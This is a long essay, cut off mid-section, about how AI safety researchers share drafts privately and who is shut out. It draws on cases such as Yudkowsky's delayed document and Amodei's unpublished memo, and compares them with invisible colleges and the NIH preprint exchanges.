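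The owner of a document decides who can open it, and the easiest choice is people the owner already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he could simply message someone he knew but had to vet a stranger. Altair was talking about hiring, but an author who wants comments quickly has the same reason to start with friends.

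People in the field often get to know each other through work. According to Transformer, funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, and most safety researchers in the Bay Area have close friends or partners in their own office or at an AI company. In a planning note for 2026, the organizers of Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, listed as a drawback that many AI companies were not within walking distance. They added that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was considering moving very close to the major companies. They also asked how much to court prestigious organizations, how much to build a warm, open community, and whether the two aims conflicted.

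Training programs help people who don't yet have a job in the field. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its largest group of year-long visitors so far and a new London office, where GovAI tried out co-working space and networking events.

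People also share documents at conferences. Weronika (2026) joined a fellowship for people who build up the field and expected to find plenty of posts about the kinds of staff the field needs. Instead, Weronika found that much of that knowledge was unwritten or in unpublished documents that people shared when they happened to meet at EA Global, the conference series of effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and funds much of AI safety.

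Someone without an employer, a program or a conference ticket may still get access to private drafts by writing good public comments. Thrasymachus, the LessWrong user who defended private drafts in 2019, gave the example of Alice, who sees Bob make good remarks online and is then more likely to show him her next draft or agree to read his. Newcomers can also write to researchers directly. In a discussion under *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, its author told a newcomer that many researchers would probably answer a polite message that didn't ask too much.

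Acquaintances have a large advantage even when an author tries to be open. Suppose an author in a field of 600 knows 60 people well and wants 20 readers. The author gives 15 places to acquaintances and the other 5 to people from the remaining 540. Each acquaintance then has a one in four chance of seeing the draft, compared with one in 108 for each stranger.

### Wei Dai's accidental invitations

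Good public work does not reliably earn invitations. Wei Dai had produced well-known writing on AI safety for years, but in the 2019 discussion reported getting into "a couple of important and still unpublished drafts" only by finding out about them by accident and asking for access. Wei Dai also feared losing invitations over one weak contribution, which could mean missing whole articles because many drafts come out much later or never. Some of the other commenters never took part in public forums, which added to the pressure because Wei Dai had to make a first impression on them through comments on somebody else's document.

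Rohin Shah, who was later one of the early readers of Carlsmith's report, replied that he had had the same experience, but not strongly or often. Raemon, of the LessWrong team, said Wei Dai's account had significantly changed their view. Raemon had not received many such invitations and had spoken to only one other person who felt this way. Raemon now thought that privacy might reassure a draft's author more than its commenters, and guessed that people relax among colleagues they know well but become anxious in documents shared with people of higher standing.

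This testimony comes from only a handful of people and is seven years old. It shows that an established contributor could miss important drafts by chance, but not how often this happened, since Wei Dai couldn't count the drafts he never heard about. A newcomer would probably have less access, because hearing about a draft by accident requires knowing people who talk about it, and an author has less reason to share a draft with a stranger who asks.

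Access to one private circle doesn't bring access to the others. After Wei Dai publicly raised the subject of private work on AI governance, someone provided a small sample of it. The governance researchers seemed to assume that companies could build safe and competitive AI at a reasonable cost, while many technical researchers publicly doubted this.

### Academics

University researchers build their careers on papers in conferences and journals, and helpful comments on someone's Google Doc don't count toward tenure. Alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits depend less on such papers and often don't write them. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the three reasons they usually gave him: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they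 are too busy. The first reason matters most for access, because an author whose intended readers are all in the shared document gains little by publishing, and a professor who isn't among them may never learn what the author concluded.

Academic publishing is also slow by the field's standards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academics who wait for the proceedings will learn of a result long after the people who commented on the draft. High computing costs have also moved work out of universities, since training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. In Weronika's analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, six large AI companies accounted for 645, nonprofits for 440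 and universities for 229. The board probably understates universities' share because they advertise many positions elsewhere.

Transformer argues that the field has become insular as a result, and that such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of that circle, which gave the publication some reason to go easier on it. The most concrete evidence is a complaint from academics who study language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, keep rediscovering known methods because they don't engage with academic venues. A good reader from language processing could quickly recognize that a method was already known.

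Academics have distrusted alignment researchers, too. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An academic with that attitude probably wouldn't have asked to see a draft. Saphra now calls safety a very hot topic in universities, so more academics may be asking to see drafts.

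Some quantitative evidence suggests that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately, though it concerns published papers rather than private discussion. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from the two fields at twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. If the few people who connect the camps are also the ones who share drafts between them, ethics researchers' access depends on them. But the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment work appears. The camps are also less distinct than the 83% suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both.

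Academics do get in when somebody goes looking for them, as Open Philanthropy did when it recruited philosophers to review Carlsmith's report.

### Independent researchers

Independent researchers live on grants or savings and have no colleagues working nearby. Frances Lorenz, in a post for the organization AI Safety Support, wrote that they lose "incidental feedback", the casual talk over lunch with people who already know the project. To get feedback, they have to send someone a draft, write a post or schedule a call. Each time they have to explain the background first, which leaves little room to explore an idea in depth.

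AI Safety Support tried to replace those lunches with online events where researchers would present their work and then discuss it freely for up to an hour and a half. One participant in the first event was "hungry for discussions" after too little contact with people in AI safety. Another said they didn't have time to attend regularly. The organizers wanted participants who already knew the field, but found them the hardest to persuade that the events were worth their time.

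Independent researchers have more trouble getting advice when their idea might also help make AI more powerful. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes someone who can find no alignment work on a promising topic. The topic may be unexplored, or others may be studying it without publishing. Asking in a public forum could draw attention to something dangerous, and asking in private requires contacts the researcher doesn't have. The author had dropped a few lines of research over such worries. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* describes a similar problem with less sensitive work. People often advise newcomers to find a project that needs doing and start on it, but its author, then a newcomer, couldn't find out which projects anyone needed.

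Other researchers have done well working in public. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes a researcher who expected to earn about $90,000 that year while setting their own research agenda, and who published most of the work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Research Without Permission* describes a newcomer with no reputation in the field who posted her ideas on LessWrong and in Discord and Slack channels, where strangers challenged them thoughtfully and in detail. She valued their criticism because they had no reason to be nice to her. These are success stories, and people who posted and heard nothing are less likely to write about it. Both accounts also concern feedback on a researcher's own work, which a newcomer can get plenty of without ever seeing anyone else's drafts.

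### Researchers far from the Bay Area

An older count in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* found 112 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours board, with 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 everywhere else, including remote work. Weronika's newer analysis sorts jobs by type of employer. Most of its 386 public-sector postings were in the United States and Britain, and the UK's AI Security Institute alone posted 215. Weronika also warns that employers fill many positions in closed rounds without advertising them. Those jobs are probably even harder to get from a distance, because applicants have to hear about them from someone.

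Better figures may become available. In spring 2026, a contractor working for MATS tried to find every AI safety organization and estimate each one's staff and spending, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*. MATS owned the data and had not yet published them when the contractor described the work.

A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked, or hoped to work, in AI safety gives some idea of how people experience distance. They rated 15 obstacles from 0 to 5. A lack of well-paid local jobs came first at 3.1, a lack of mentorship second at 3.0, and a lack of good feedback on their work eleventh at 2.1. Technical people rated the lack of feedback 2.5, compared with 1.2 among governance people. Two-thirds of those who answered said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected. None of the 15 obstacles was about private drafts, and people who don't know a document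 exists are unlikely to report lacking access to it.

For the rest of the world there are only individual accounts. In *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, a former editor in Russian-language media who has since moved to the US describes informal networks as the hardest barrier, because people can't overcome it by their own effort. A candidate can make up for an unfamiliar degree with a good portfolio, but somebody else has to send the Slack invitation. Watching a conference online doesn't help much, since the livestream leaves out the hallway conversations. In *First impressions of the EA/AI safety ecosystem* (2026), an enterprise software professional in Bangalore who had spent about three months getting to know the field compares it to a hip part of town full of cafes that most people can't get into. The author found the field unusually lively, but thought people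 shared many opportunities in closed conversations. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* describes an earlier stage of the problem in Africa, where few researchers or officials know about AI safety at all.

The Russian-speaking editor also says that AI safety researchers expect writers to state their assumptions and how confident they are. In some other traditions, writers show authority by drawing everything together without visible hedging, which AI safety researchers may mistake for weaker thinking. If that is right, Bob's good remarks will impress Alice less when he writes them in a style she isn't used to, and even the public route to an invitation favors people who already sound like insiders.

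Living near a hub helps but doesn't guarantee access. One independent researcher in London had nearly been hired by research organizations there, including DeepMind, but still found it hard to build research skills without feedback from more experienced people.

### Company staff and everyone else

AI company employees know things that even well-connected outsiders don't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists some of them: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data that companies use to adjust their models, and the results of internal tests. The research that companies do publish is widely cited. In a sample of research on generative AI, five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper, compared with about 22 for six leading universities. Some companies publish almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example,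 had raised $3 billion and employed about 50 people, but its public output consisted of a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*.

In January 2023 a LessWrong user asked whether secrecy had already made independent safety research ineffective. MIRI had kept most of its work private for four years, and OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. An outsider might spend a year on a problem that a company had already solved or a training method it had already dropped. The user concluded that most of the work outsiders could safely do was ineffective.

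Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works closely with AI companies, tried to estimate the information gap between people inside and outside those companies in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He imagined choosing between a job at a leading company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would know some number of months later. He thought the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball could see 2.5 months ahead. Company employees he asked gave similar answers.

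Shlegeris argues that employees know only a little more than outsiders, because companies now release models soon after finishing them and most of what matters about misalignment doesn't depend on secret details of training. One exception was OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which the company kept secret for about 10 months. Staff also know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, which he considers their most important advantage. But employees usually see only part of what their own company knows, and they wait for news of its competitors like everyone else.

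If Shlegeris is right, the 2023 argument was too pessimistic, at least for people like him. A year-long project can still be worthwhile if its author started with information 2.5 months out of date. But Shlegeris often talks to company researchers. They usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but occasionally someone lets slip what sounds like an important secret. An independent researcher in Bangalore hears none of this. The gap between well-connected and unconnected outsiders may be larger than the 2.5 months Shlegeris estimated, but nobody has measured it.

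He also expects the companies' advantage to grow if one of them pulls far ahead and no longer needs to release its best models. *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, treats this as an urgent problem. In late June the most powerful internal models were not for sale, and almost no outside safety group could use them. The post illustrates the problem with a forecast in which AI makes software research 2.8 times faster in June 2028, but only about 2 times faster for people using models three months older. By February 2029 the speedups are 84 and 9 times. The author expects this to overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do other kinds of work.

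Access to unreleased models, like access to drafts, has depended on personal contacts. One commenter recalled that outside researchers could once get the raw version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, by sending a Slack message, which was easy if they knew whom to message. By mid-2026, outsiders couldn't always tell who had special access. When commenters asked which groups could use Anthropic's Claude Fable without its restrictions on AI research, someone answered that Apollo could not, and a METR employee didn't remember exactly what METR was allowed to reveal. Another commenter defended such secrecy, arguing that disclosure would lead other organizations to pester the companies for the same treatment.

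### Is the filtering justified?

Defenders of private drafts argue that good readers have little time, that comments from strangers are worse on average, and that outsiders can earn invitations through public work.

Readers' time is scarce. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found too few senior researchers to mentor and supervise newcomers. One fieldbuilder expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 people in technical work.

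Suppose 2,250 newcomers each write one draft a year, and three experienced people each spend an hour on it. If 200 people are experienced enough and they split the 6,750 hours equally, each would spend about 34 hours a year, or less than one working week. This seems manageable, but the requests wouldn't be spread evenly. If half of them went to the 20 best-known researchers, each of those researchers would spend about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. Famous researchers therefore have good reason to turn most strangers away, but many of their less famous colleagues could probably read more drafts than they do.

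The claim that outsiders can earn invitations is weaker. Thrasymachus made it on the condition that people inside these networks look for good posts and comments from outside. Raemon answered that they generally don't, and that saying they could won't change this. Neither offered data. Wei Dai had a long public record and still wasn't told about important drafts, which fits Raemon's view. The independent researchers who did well in public show that good work can attract criticism and money, but not that it leads others to share their drafts.

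The poor average quality of strangers' comments is a good reason to limit the number of readers, but not to fill every place with friends. Suppose each of an author's colleagues has a 10% chance of noticing an ordinary error. Twenty colleagues will catch it 88% of the time, and eighteen will catch it 85% of the time. Suppose the draft also contains an error that all of them miss because they share the same assumptions, and that a competent outsider has a 20% chance of noticing it. Replacing two colleagues with two such outsiders lowers the chance of catching the ordinary error by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of catching the one they all miss from zero to 36%. The author has to do all the work of finding them, while much of the benefit goes to people who later rely on the draft.

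## What is lost when a draft or its comments never become public?

People who weren't invited to read a draft usually lose little if its author publishes it a few months later, but they lose more if publication takes years or never happens. How much more is hard to say, because people can only examine cases where the text, or someone's memory of it, eventually became public.

### A delay of four and a half years

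An AI researcher once asked Yudkowsky what would make an AGI project worth joining. The written answer, Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, dates from November 2017, but MIRI did not publish it until May 2022. Yudkowsky thought no such project existed, and listed six things it would need:

- **Trustworthy command.** The people who control the AI, legally and in practice, understand how hard and dangerous alignment is.
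- **Research closure.** The organization can keep ideas within a trusted group and doesn't release them by default.
- **Operational security.** A major government couldn't quietly steal the code.
- **Commitment to the common good.** Leaders and staff credibly care about people alive today and about the long-term future.
- **Alignment mindset.** Somebody who can invent deep new safety measures has the power to insist on them.
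- **Resources.** The project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

He described several levels of performance for each requirement. In security, for instance, the "token" level means that random people can't wander through the building. At the "adequate" level, the code runs in a guarded server room with no connection to the outside.

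Yudkowsky wanted this much secrecy because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year. During that time, a project would have an AGI that it couldn't yet safely use to stop others from destroying the world, but anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. He thought that even if only the main ideas leaked, a rival might need just a tenth of the labor to build a dangerous version. In his view, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI came close to meeting the requirement for alignment mindset, and OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind on several other requirements, although its safety research was better.

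The researcher who asked could read all this, and so could MIRI's staff. Nobody has said publicly who else saw it. Outsiders had the headings, because MIRI listed nearly the same requirements in one sentence of a 2017 strategy summary and promised to say more later, but not the levels, most of the reasoning or the verdicts on particular companies.

When the document came out, the MIRI employee who posted it explained on LessWrong that several colleagues had wanted to release it for years, but MIRI had repeatedly failed to produce a rewrite it was happy with. The employee finally proposed publishing the original almost unedited, and Yudkowsky agreed, provided that reminders of its age appeared throughout. MIRI had also become less sure of the best way forward and more interested in candid public discussion, and Yudkowsky and Soares had more time to share their views because they were no longer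 focusing on alignment research themselves. By this account, MIRI held the document back because it was dissatisfied with the draft, not because it feared an information hazard.

Parts of it were out of date by then. Yudkowsky had worried that Elon Musk might be able to sway OpenAI's board, but Musk left the board in February 2018, three months after Yudkowsky wrote the document. Yudkowsky had also written that, with enough money, he would try to start a serious project by moving the OpenAI researchers who could pass a screening into a separate organization. A group of researchers left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and went on to found Anthropic. Nothing suggests that they were following his advice, or that he would have approved of the result. But people deciding whether to join, fund or criticize the new company could have compared it with his six requirements if the document had been public,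 and many of them had already decided by May 2022.

### A memo known only from its author's memory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" when the field was still arguing about whether simply making neural networks bigger would work. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had shown it to only a few people and some other documents to almost no one. He was partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret and gave a patent on it to the British Admiralty. Amodei conceded that people in Silicon Valley who make such comparisons may be deluding themselves. The Information reports that he wrote early OpenAI memos on computers disconnected from the internet to prevent remote hacking.

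According to Amodei, the hypothesis is that clever new methods matter much less than researchers think, and that the important things are plenty of computing power, good data, a training objective that rewards the right thing, and a network that doesn't hinder learning. Older designs for processing text did hinder it, because they lost information from much earlier in the text. The transformer, the design behind current language models, removed that obstacle. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that he still held the hypothesis and that models were now improving in the same way when developers trained them by trial and error on tasks such as math and coding.

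Both times Amodei recalled that the document listed seven factors, but he didn't give the same seven.

| Factor | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, including its breadth |
| Training objective | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the model | Yes | No |
| Length of training | No | Yes |
| Design that suits the structure of the data | Yes | No |
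| Numerical stability | Yes | Yes, as the sixth and seventh factors |

In 2023 he said he had forgotten the seventh factor, although he had already named seven.

The document's date is also uncertain. In 2026 Amodei placed it in 2017 but said that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, had just come out. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether he had written the document just before or just after the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture GPT-1 uses. The two recollections can't both be right unless he meant that GPT-1 was still in development.

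Anyone might misremember such details after six or more years, but they matter here because Amodei compares the document to "The Bitter Lesson", a famous essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, and calls the two hypotheses basically the same. Sutton published that essay in March 2019. Amodei was about 21 months ahead if he wrote his version when the transformer paper appeared, and about nine months ahead if he wrote it when GPT-1 came out. He has also said, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, that he and his future cofounders were among the first to recognize scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead where he hoped. These statements are compatible if he had a general hunch in 2017 and measurements two years later, but without the text, readers can't tell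 how much of his later view was already in the hunch.

It is hard to check the accuracy of predictions in a document that was never published. A reader would need to know what the author predicted, how confidently, and which parts turned out wrong. A 2017 forecast of which abilities would appear and at what cost would be more impressive than "more computing power helps", which would be a modest claim even then. An author who summarizes an old prediction from memory is likely to remember the parts that held up best.

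No copy of the memo seems to have become public. Many of OpenAI's early records came out in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, but the memo doesn't appear to be among them. One reason may be that the lawyers had little use for a theory of why neural networks learn, because the judge, according to The Information, told the jury that this was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

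For comparison, OpenAI has published some of its emails from the same period. On July 12, 2017, its cofounder Ilya Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion in hardware spending. Anyone can see when he made that forecast and compare the figure with what companies have spent since.

Amodei told Patel that he should probably release the memo for historical reasons, but that nobody would learn anything new from it. The idea is probably no longer news, but outsiders can't reconstruct the memo's influence. The few people who read it may have acted on it or repeated it in their own work, and they had nothing public to cite. Accounts of who first persuaded OpenAI to bet on scale therefore rely largely on the memories of people who have gained a great deal from having been right.

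### Objections that disappear

When an author rejects a comment on a private draft, outsiders never see the objection or the reply. If the objection was good, they will trust the published text too much. If it was bad, somebody will eventually raise it again and the author will have to repeat the reply.

After Yudkowsky's document was published, a visible objection led to a public explanation of MIRI's broader strategy. In the LessWrong comments, the MIRI employee said the organization planned to start with a limited AGI that would carry out a few specific tasks and end the immediate danger. A more ambitious system could come later and pursue what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

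A researcher objected that the limited system might be harder to build. The researcher argued that what an agent wants is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description, while an instruction such as "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" does not, because "undesirable side effects" covers an enormous number of things. Yudkowsky replied that developers would have to infer human preferences from the judgments of people whom a highly capable AI could fool. Making an AI that accepts correction looked much easier to him. The researcher then proposed a way around this difficulty.

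The MIRI employee then conceded that the limited system might not be easier in every respect, or might even be harder. The stronger argument was about time, since nobody could get the ambitious system working within the few months or years before somebody else built a dangerous AGI. MIRI's recommendation still stood, but readers learned that it depended on a deadline and that a researcher who expected more time could reasonably reject it. If the researcher had made the same objection in the margin of a private draft, the author might have changed a sentence and resolved the thread, and later readers would have seen only the recommendation.

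Outsiders usually can't tell whether a private reader noticed a flaw. They know that no early reviewer of the *AI 2027* forecast raised titotal's objections, but only because one of its authors told them. If a reviewer had raised one and the authors had dismissed it, the published forecast would have looked the same.

### Disagreements that outsiders can't see

Two groups can also build on incompatible assumptions for years if one of them writes mostly in private. Wei Dai heard from a source that much of the discussion of AI strategy and governance wasn't public. Some of it took a long time to turn into a book or paper. The participants held some of it back because of information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, which means that when many people can each release something dangerous, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to release it even if everyone else holds back.

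The small sample of private documents that Wei Dai then received seemed at least somewhat representative. Their authors appeared to think safe and competitive AI was affordable, so they worried mainly about a race to the bottom, in which some developers skimp on safety to get ahead. Technical researchers who doubted that any feasible investment would make AI both safe and competitive were suggesting that the world would at some point have to stop, limit or slow AI development. An agreement that made every developer invest in safety would prevent the race to the bottom, but it wouldn't help if no feasible investment were enough.

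One person who replied had the same impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, except for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another suggested persuading safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organizations that AI could not be both safe and competitive, and asking them to pass the message on.

Wei Dai doubted that governance researchers could rely on pessimistic safety researchers to tell them how hard alignment was. The most pessimistic researchers were hard to find, and at least one had left a safety organization partly because its approach seemed bound to fail. Most of those who stayed didn't think it was their job to gather evidence that the problem was too hard. If a few did speak to governance researchers, their listeners would probably dismiss them as outliers. Wei Dai therefore favored a private forum for such doubts, though it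 would have kept the evidence from outsiders.

Somebody replied that their impressions were quite different, but dropped the subject because neither person could settle it without discussing specific people. They also couldn't establish how large the hidden disagreement was, because the evidence for it was private too.

Another participant, who claimed a position about midway between the two sides, thought they had substantive disagreements about how likely it was that AI built within 25 years would be impossible to align, whether extreme international cooperation was plausible, and how much governance researchers needed to protect their credibility. This participant put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at about 10%, the chance of a version that resists correction at about 6%, and the chance of extreme cooperation at about 5%. Someone with those estimates would want more work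 on the worst case but, like this participant, would also want many governance researchers to keep preparing for milder ones. The private documents may therefore have reflected a considered bet rather than ignorance of the technical debate.

Readers can't check which it was, because Wei Dai didn't identify the documents. The conclusion is one person's reading of a small sample that someone else chose. Still, governance researchers could read the technical arguments on LessWrong, while technical researchers without access to the documents couldn't challenge the assumptions in them.

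### Repeated work and dead links

People also repeat work that others have done in private, as most entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest did. Those entrants at least got a reply, and some won a prize. Someone who spends six months rediscovering an idea from a private document may never find out that it already existed, and neither may their funder.

Some repetition is useful, because a result is more credible if two groups reach it independently. But this only helps if both groups publish, or at least compare results. If only one publishes, everyone else sees a single unconfirmed result.

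Access can also end after people start relying on a text. An author may restrict an old file while tidying up, or lose it along with a work account after changing jobs. Nobody can then check a claim in a public post that depended on the link. People who once had access may remember the argument, but they tend to remember its conclusion better than the conditions attached to it. People in the 2025 dispute about what Open Philanthropy used to believe about AI timelines relied heavily on such memories, and dated notes might have quickly settled parts of it.

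### The case that little is lost

Many drafts stay private because they aren't good. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge gives a very rough idea of how many are weak, since more than 70% of the proposals won nothing, even though entrants had tried to meet published criteria and hoped to be paid. Experienced researchers might do better, but their private files also contain half-formed notes that were never meant for an audience. If they posted everything, readers would spend a lot of time on weak material.

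Authors hold back good drafts as well as weak ones. MIRI's staff thought Yudkowsky's document was worth releasing but took four and a half years to release it because they wanted it to be better written.

Good ideas also tend to reappear in other people's work. Sutton published much the same argument as Amodei, and by 2023 Amodei thought everyone knew it. Yudkowsky described organizations with only token secrecy, where somebody always tells a researcher who is reluctant to publish that another person will probably publish a similar idea six months later. He thought that attitude inadequate for a serious project.

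How much is lost depends on how quickly unpublished ideas reappear in public. If half of the remaining unpublished ideas reappear every six months, only one in 512 would still be unknown after the 54 months that Yudkowsky's document stayed private. If it takes five years for half of them to reappear, 54% would still be unknown. Nobody has measured this rate, and the known cases are misleading because people don't notice the ideas that never reappear.

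The third defense is that some secrecy prevents harm. Yudkowsky feared that a leak could destroy the world, and Amodei had Szilard in mind. Their argument is hard to test because when secrecy works, there is nothing to observe. It is also partly at odds with the second defense, because if ideas reappear within six months, hiding a dangerous one delays its spread by only six months. That delay could still matter in a close race, especially for a project that hides many ideas at once. If ideas reappear slowly, secrecy protects people for longer, but useful ideas also stay lost for longer.

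Dangerous ideas seem likely to reappear sooner than useful ones, though someone could make both arguments by claiming the opposite. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so more people are probably working toward an unpublished insight about capabilities than toward one about alignment. This suggests that secrecy delays the dangerous ideas it is meant to contain less than it delays useful ones.

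Secrecy may also make the ideas worse. In an old LessWrong argument about a topic that was off limits on the site, one commenter wrote that secret knowledge "increasingly isn't possible, and increasingly isn't knowledge", reasoning that almost nobody can do science alone or in secret. This objection is strongest for texts like Amodei's memo, which only a few people saw, since a document with twenty good readers is hardly written alone.

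### How to find out

A direct test would be to open a random sample of drafts, perhaps at least five years old, from several organizations. Somebody other than the authors would first remove anything still dangerous. Independent readers who didn't know who wrote the drafts would then judge the quality of each one and search for the date when its main idea first appeared in public. They could also compare the objections in the margins with the criticism the published version later received.

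If a lot is lost, the readers should find strong drafts with no public equivalent, and good objections that nobody has raised since. Otherwise, most of the drafts should turn out to be weak, or their ideas should have appeared elsewhere within a year or two, and public critics should have found most of the serious objections on their own. Wei Dai's claim would need a different, easier test. Someone could anonymously survey governance and technical researchers on how likely a reasonable investment in safety is to produce safe and competitive AI, and see how far apart the two groups' answers are.

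The sample of drafts would have to be fairly large. If one draft in twenty contained something important that never resurfaced, a random sample of 20 would miss all such drafts 36% of the time, while a sample of 100 would miss them less than 1% of the time. Drafts that people or organizations volunteer, as MIRI did with Yudkowsky's, can't replace a random sample, because they are most likely to volunteer the ones they are comfortable showing.

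## What happened in other sciences that relied on privately circulated drafts?

Nobody has run such a test in alignment research. But scientists in older fields mailed each other unpublished papers long before Google Docs, and some people counted who received them and measured what changed when communication became cheaper.

### Invisible colleges

In letters from the 1640s, the chemist Robert Boyle wrote of "our invisible college", an informal circle of natural philosophers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived the phrase in 1963, in a description quoted in *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012). Price thought science had grown too large for anyone to follow a whole field, so researchers in each specialty formed unofficial groups of up to about 100 people. They sent each other preprints and even "pre-preprints" of work in progress. They also visited the same few research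 centers, so within several years everyone who mattered had worked with everyone else.

For a 1969 paper, the sociologist Diana Crane tested whether such groups existed by mailing a questionnaire to scientists who had all published on one problem, asking about their ties to other researchers. They named people outside the problem area as often as people inside it. A tie to one highly productive scientist was enough to make a less productive one part of a large network of communication and influence. Her 1972 book drew on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, and suggested that a scientist's position in the network affected how soon they heard about new work.

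These findings fit Wei Dai's experience of learning about important drafts by accident, since one well-placed contact can determine whether a researcher hears about a draft. But Crane measured ties between people, not which drafts each of them could read or whether the network improved anyone's research. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called her model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited, though she thought most later studies had supported it. Harvey objects that the theory assumes a fast-growing science must have invisible colleges, and so can't show that they cause the growth.

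Crawford (1971), in *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research*, found that 73% of sleep researchers belonged to an informal network. News that reached the network's core could have reached 95% of its members, or 69% of the whole field. In a field of 600, the 31% left out would be about 185 people. The number who missed the news would be higher, because Crawford traced the routes news could take, and someone still had to pass it on.

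Crane also distinguished invisible colleges from "schools", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may start their own journal to avoid outside referees. She thought regular contact with other fields kept a college from turning into a school. Transformer's criticism of AI safety as insular amounts to a concern that the field has become a school.

### Preprints by post

In January 1961 Errett Albritton, an administrator at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), invited Francis Crick to join a new network for circulating unpublished papers. Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the idea "fills me with horror". *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) points out that Crick had spent much of the previous six years circulating his own informal papers in a private network called the RNA Tie Club.

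Albritton went ahead without him. Each Information Exchange Group covered one narrow topic. A member could send the NIH anything, such as a preprint, a comment on someone else's paper or a request for information. The NIH copied the pages exactly as they arrived and mailed them to every other member for free. *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971) reports that a chairman, usually a leading scientist in the area, picked the first members and had the final say on later ones, who were nominated or applied. Members agreed to treat each memo as a personal communication and to give its author due credit if a question of priority arose.

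The first group, on how cells turn food into usable energy, grew from 32 members to 735. James Watson and Marshall Nirenberg opened a group on nucleic acids and the genetic code in early 1966, and over 1,100 scientists joined immediately. When the program closed in February 1967, its seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos.

Some well-connected scientists saw little need for exchange groups. The biologist Sydney Brenner declined to help start one because his informal contacts were enough. Alignment researchers gave David Krueger much the same reason for not writing papers. Scientists without such contacts had more to gain. David Green, who chaired the first group, said the exchange kept members abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as Americans.

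The evidence that the groups helped research is weaker than it first looks. Cobb reports that 94% of the people who answered the question (456 of 483) said a memo had improved a research decision. Only 1,077 members returned the form, and the 456 are 12% of the membership. The form also asked people to identify the memo by number, which must have put off many who had benefited. The true share of members who benefited could be almost anywhere between 12% and 94%.

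Albritton wanted a "continuing international congress by mail", but there was little discussion. About 90% of the first group's memos were papers that later appeared in journals. In an earlier survey of the group on interferon, an antiviral protein, 48% of the 120 respondents said the exchange had prevented duplicated research, but only 12% said it had let authors get valuable comments before publication. Heenan and Weeks thought the survey's wording encouraged favorable answers, so even 12% may be too high.

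Members could send in a half-page objection at no cost but rarely did, possibly because each memo went to hundreds of people under its author's name. Sharing a rough criticism that way is closer to posting on LessWrong than to writing in the margin of a friend's draft.

### How the journals helped end it

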